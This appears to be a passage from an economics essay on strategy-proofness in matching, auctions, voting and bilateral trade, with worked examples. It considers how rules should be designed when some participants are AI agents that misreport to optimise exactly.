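Returning from EADA to DA leaves the average student only a tenth of a place lower on their preference list. The gap between DA and the rank-minimising rule is much larger, but part of it arises because DA respects priorities. TTC is a better comparison because, like the rank-minimising rule, it leaves many students with justified envy. The average student does 0.4 places worse under TTC than under the rank-minimising rule.

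These figures assume honest reports, but exact students would not always report honestly. Suppose Ann and Bob both rank three schools A, B, C, while Cleo ranks them C, B, A. If all three report honestly, the rank-minimising rule gives Cleo C and draws lots between Ann and Bob for A. If Ann instead ranks B last, placing her there adds 3 to the total of ranks rather than 2, so the rule gives her A for certain. If Bob does the same, four assignments tie for the lowest total, and an even draw among them leaves Cleo without C half the time.

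Ortega and Klein simulated misreporting by 20 to 80 per cent of the students who had a reason to lie. The average barely changed because the liars' gains almost exactly offset other students' losses, so misreporting can do a good deal of harm even when the average is stable.

### Auctions and elections

When bidders have fixed values and enough money, the Vickrey auction is efficient, voluntary, unsubsidised and strategy-proof. Shinozaki reviews results showing that no auction of several units has all four properties once payments can affect how much bidders value the goods.

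In an example adapted from his paper, Ann would pay 5 for one unit or 6 for two, and Bob would pay 2 for each. The Vickrey auction gives them one unit each and charges Ann 2 and Bob 1. Because Ann paid 3 less than she was willing to, she has more money left and would now pay 3 for a second unit. Bob would sell his unit for anything above 2, so the allocation is inefficient.

The conflict arises even with a single item if bidders have strict budgets that only they know, as an AI agent with a secret spending limit does. If the budgets are public, an auction with all four properties exists again. A designer can also keep strategy-proofness, efficiency and voluntary participation by allowing subsidies. Shinozaki's solution was the NOM auction with free wins. Exact bidders never settle on any set of reports in that auction, so a designer who expects such bidders gives up little by abandoning it.

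Under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof voting rule either has a dictator or allows at most two possible winners. A lottery is one way to avoid both restrictions. If the organiser draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice, no voter can gain by lying, but a candidate with 10 per cent support has a one-in-ten chance of winning.

Voting can be strategy-proof when the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options closer to their ideal. If three committee members want to spend 3, 5 and 9, the organiser can choose the middle figure, 5. The member who wants 9 could change the result only by reporting less than 5, which would move the result further from 9. But this protection disappears if voters' preferences don't fit this pattern.

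### Settling for less than strategy-proofness

A designer who thinks strategy-proofness sacrifices too much has alternatives to non-obvious manipulability (NOM). Suppose a buyer and seller trade whenever the bid is at least the asking price, at a price halfway between the two. If their values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and both optimize exactly, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer bids 0.83 plus two-thirds of their value and the seller asks 2.50 plus two-thirds of theirs.

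| Rule | Traders | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 5 | Any | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Halfway price | Both honest | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Halfway price | Both exact | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| Halfway price | Honest buyer, exact seller | 0.37 | 1.11 | 1.48 |

The designer can calculate and publish the most that any lie could gain. Under the halfway rule it is 5, which a buyer who values the item at 10 gains by bidding 0 instead of 10 against a seller who asks 0. The designer could lower this limit by using the halfway price in only one deal in a hundred, chosen at random after the reports are in, and a fixed price in the rest. No lie could then gain more than 0.05 on average, but the benefit of the halfway price would also shrink a hundredfold.

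A low bound on the gain from lying may persuade people that lying isn't worth the effort, but an AI agent that can search for lies with almost no effort has a reason to take even a small gain. The bound also doesn't limit the harm to others. In the two-unit uniform-price auction, the bidder who lied gained 0.90 and the seller lost 9.90.

Average gains are even weaker evidence, because they don't show how large the largest gain is. Ortega and Klein call the gains from manipulating the rank-minimising rule tiny because the average student in the Budapest data could improve by less than two places. But two places is a lot when the average rank of students' assignments is already 1.5.

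The designer can accept that traders will lie, predict the equilibrium, and judge the rule by its result. In one equilibrium, two exact traders gain more from the halfway rule than from the fixed price, even though both misreport. But they might settle on another equilibrium, in which the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 10, and they never trade. Neither can gain by changing alone.

The revelation principle also applies to equilibrium play, so the organiser can ask traders for their true values and submit their equilibrium bids for them. In the example, the two then trade if the buyer's reported value is at least 2.50 above the seller's, at a price of 1.67 plus a third of the sum of their reported values. Reporting honestly is now a best response if the other trader is honest. An honest buyer who faces an exact seller gains 0.70 on average, instead of 0.37.

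This works only if the organiser is right about how the values are distributed. Suppose sellers' values actually lie between 0 and 5. A buyer who values the item at 10 and reports 10 always trades and gains 4.17 on average. If the buyer reports 7.50 instead, they still always trade, and their average gain rises to 5. With a fixed price, the same mistake might lead the organiser to choose a poor price but would give nobody a reason to lie.

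Accurate beliefs can be valuable, though. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a designer who knows both distributions can always achieve at least half of the possible gains from trade without a subsidy. For some distributions, half is the most the designer can achieve. A fixed price cannot guarantee any constant percentage of the gains, however small.

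### Agents only, or agents and people

If all the bidders are AI agents, the designer can reasonably assume equilibrium play when choosing a rule, provided the designer has good data on values and the agents act independently. The designer should also test which equilibrium the agents reach. Exact agents don't need the organiser to compute their bids, but asking for true values gives them a natural equilibrium to settle on. If the data are poor or conditions change quickly, a strategy-proof rule is safer, because the agents don't have to predict one another.

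In a market with both people and agents, the halfway rule favours the agents, and honest people would gain more from a fixed price. Publishing a bound on the gains from manipulation doesn't solve this, since the agents can still collect whatever gains the bound allows. Having the mechanism play the best response for everyone protects people only while the organiser's beliefs are accurate, so strategy-proofness is the better default for people.

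If all the people are on one side of the market, the designer may need strategy-proofness only for that side. Lin and colleagues cite a mechanism by Dobzinski and Shaulker that is strategy-proof for the seller but relies on equilibrium play by the buyer. It guarantees 74.6 per cent of the highest possible welfare, slightly more than the 73.8 per cent guaranteed by a fixed price.

In matching, people can be the side that proposes. If job applicants propose and employers use AI agents, the applicants do best by being honest. But the employers' agents can still lie. In the market with two students and two schools, one lie by a school moves both students from their first choice to their second.
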